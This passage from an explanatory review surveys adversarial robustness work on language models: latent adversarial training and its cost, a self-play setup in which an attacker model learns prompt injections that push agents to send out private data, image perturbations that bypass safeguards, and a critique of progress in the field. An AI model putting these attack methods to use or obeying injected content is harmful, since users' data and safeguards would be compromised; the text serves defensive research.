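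Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread through the network. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, they compared ordinary refusal training with a version that added attacks on both embeddings and activations:

| Training | Best of six attacks | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% | 0 |
| Refusals only | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100% | 1 |
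| Refusals with both kinds of attack | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% | 9 |

On the same scale, R2D2's compute was 6,558 in their tests on the older Llama-2. But counting passes exaggerates the practical difference. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a saving of about 36-fold in GPU hours.

They also tested whether the training removes dangerous knowledge or only hides it. After using several methods to make a model forget facts about biology and hacking, they retrained it on two examples of the forgotten material, up to 20 times. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost test performance in models trained without latent attacks and 59.9% in models trained with them, so most of the knowledge was evidently still there.

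The method is hard to tune, and all of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. So did a recent application, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses latent adversarial training to make three open models less likely to leak information.

### Self-play at OpenAI

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a language model to attack other models with ordinary text. The training used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent commercial model, and they call it the largest safety training run ever documented. Most of the attacks are prompt injections against agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as searching the web or editing files.

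One round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick an ordinary task, a defending model and a harmful goal, such as sending out private data.
2. Let the attacker alter one piece of untrusted material that the defender will read. It may try its attack on the defender several times before submitting a final version.
3. Reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
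4. Run the defender, and reward the attacker if the goal was achieved. Reward the defender if it resisted and still finished its task.
5. Update both models.

Like KataGo, the attacker trains against opponents that improve along with it. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers used a varied group of defenders. In a controlled comparison, defenders trained by self-play improved faster and became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker.

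OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On one difficult category of prompt injection, GPT-5.1 had resisted 5.2% of attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In held-out scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human contestants had written for that competition. On other held-out tasks and attacks, its resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

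These improvements are large, but the highest figures should be interpreted with care. Several generations of other changes separate GPT-5.1 from GPT-5.6. The human attacks were written for older models, so none was adaptive. GPT-Red also helped train the model it was testing, and in Go, each defended version of KataGo did well against the attacker it had trained on but lost to a new one. A stricter test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

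### Pictures bring the gradient back

Many language models now accept images, which gives attackers continuous inputs again. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that altered pictures roughly doubled the number of harmful responses in tests that included BLIP-2, a small image-and-text model. The attack by Nie and colleagues showed that altered pictures can also cause large commercial models to misinterpret what the pictures show.

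Training on hostile text does not directly protect a model against faint image perturbations computed with a gradient. OpenAI's self-play includes images, but they pose a different threat because the attacker makes them with an image generator and relies on what the defender can read in them. GPT-Red also had less training on images than on text.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a decade of work has left even the simple problem of small image perturbations mostly unsolved, and that language models have made the situation worse. The version for a 2026 conference is titled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

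They say the problems are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and no norm limits how far the attacker can change the input. An image classifier has to label each picture correctly, so it makes sense to study inputs close to that picture. A chatbot should never give instructions for a weapon, whatever the user typed, so a defense has to cover every possible input. The problems are harder to solve because searching over text works badly and people still found better attacks than programs did, which leaves developers training against attacks they already know. They are harder to evaluate because the judge is often another language model, the defended model may change without notice, and a test of usefulness has to cover everything people do with a chatbot.

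The work on embeddings and activations supports the last point. R2D2 looked useful until researchers tested it with chat formatting. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic judge counted as successful had failed.

The claim about definition is weaker for prompt injection. Whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address is a question of fact, and a limit on which material the attacker can alter partly serves as a perturbation budget. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of such an attack is often clear. Whether content is harmful remains a matter of judgement, and OpenAI also relies on a written scoring guide to assess it.

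Rando and colleagues' argument about solving the problem is now partly out of date. GPT-Red found working attacks in more of the competition's scenarios than human experts had, though its developers caution that people may still come up with kinds of attack that it misses. A developer with a strong automated attacker can keep making new attacks against the current model, which Rando and colleagues thought was out of reach.

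Evaluation has improved the least. OpenAI ran these tests itself, mostly on private data, against a model whose weights outsiders can't inspect. An academic group therefore couldn't repeat them the way it could repeat the Redwood experiment.

Rando and colleagues agree that newer models are probably harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved. If the 4% figure were an independent chance of success on each attempt, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks may resist every attack, and a company can block a user who keeps trying. But an attacker will choose the tasks where the model is weakest. The paper's title is too strong for prompt injection in 2026, where measured robustness has clearly risen, but its warning about the worst case still holds.
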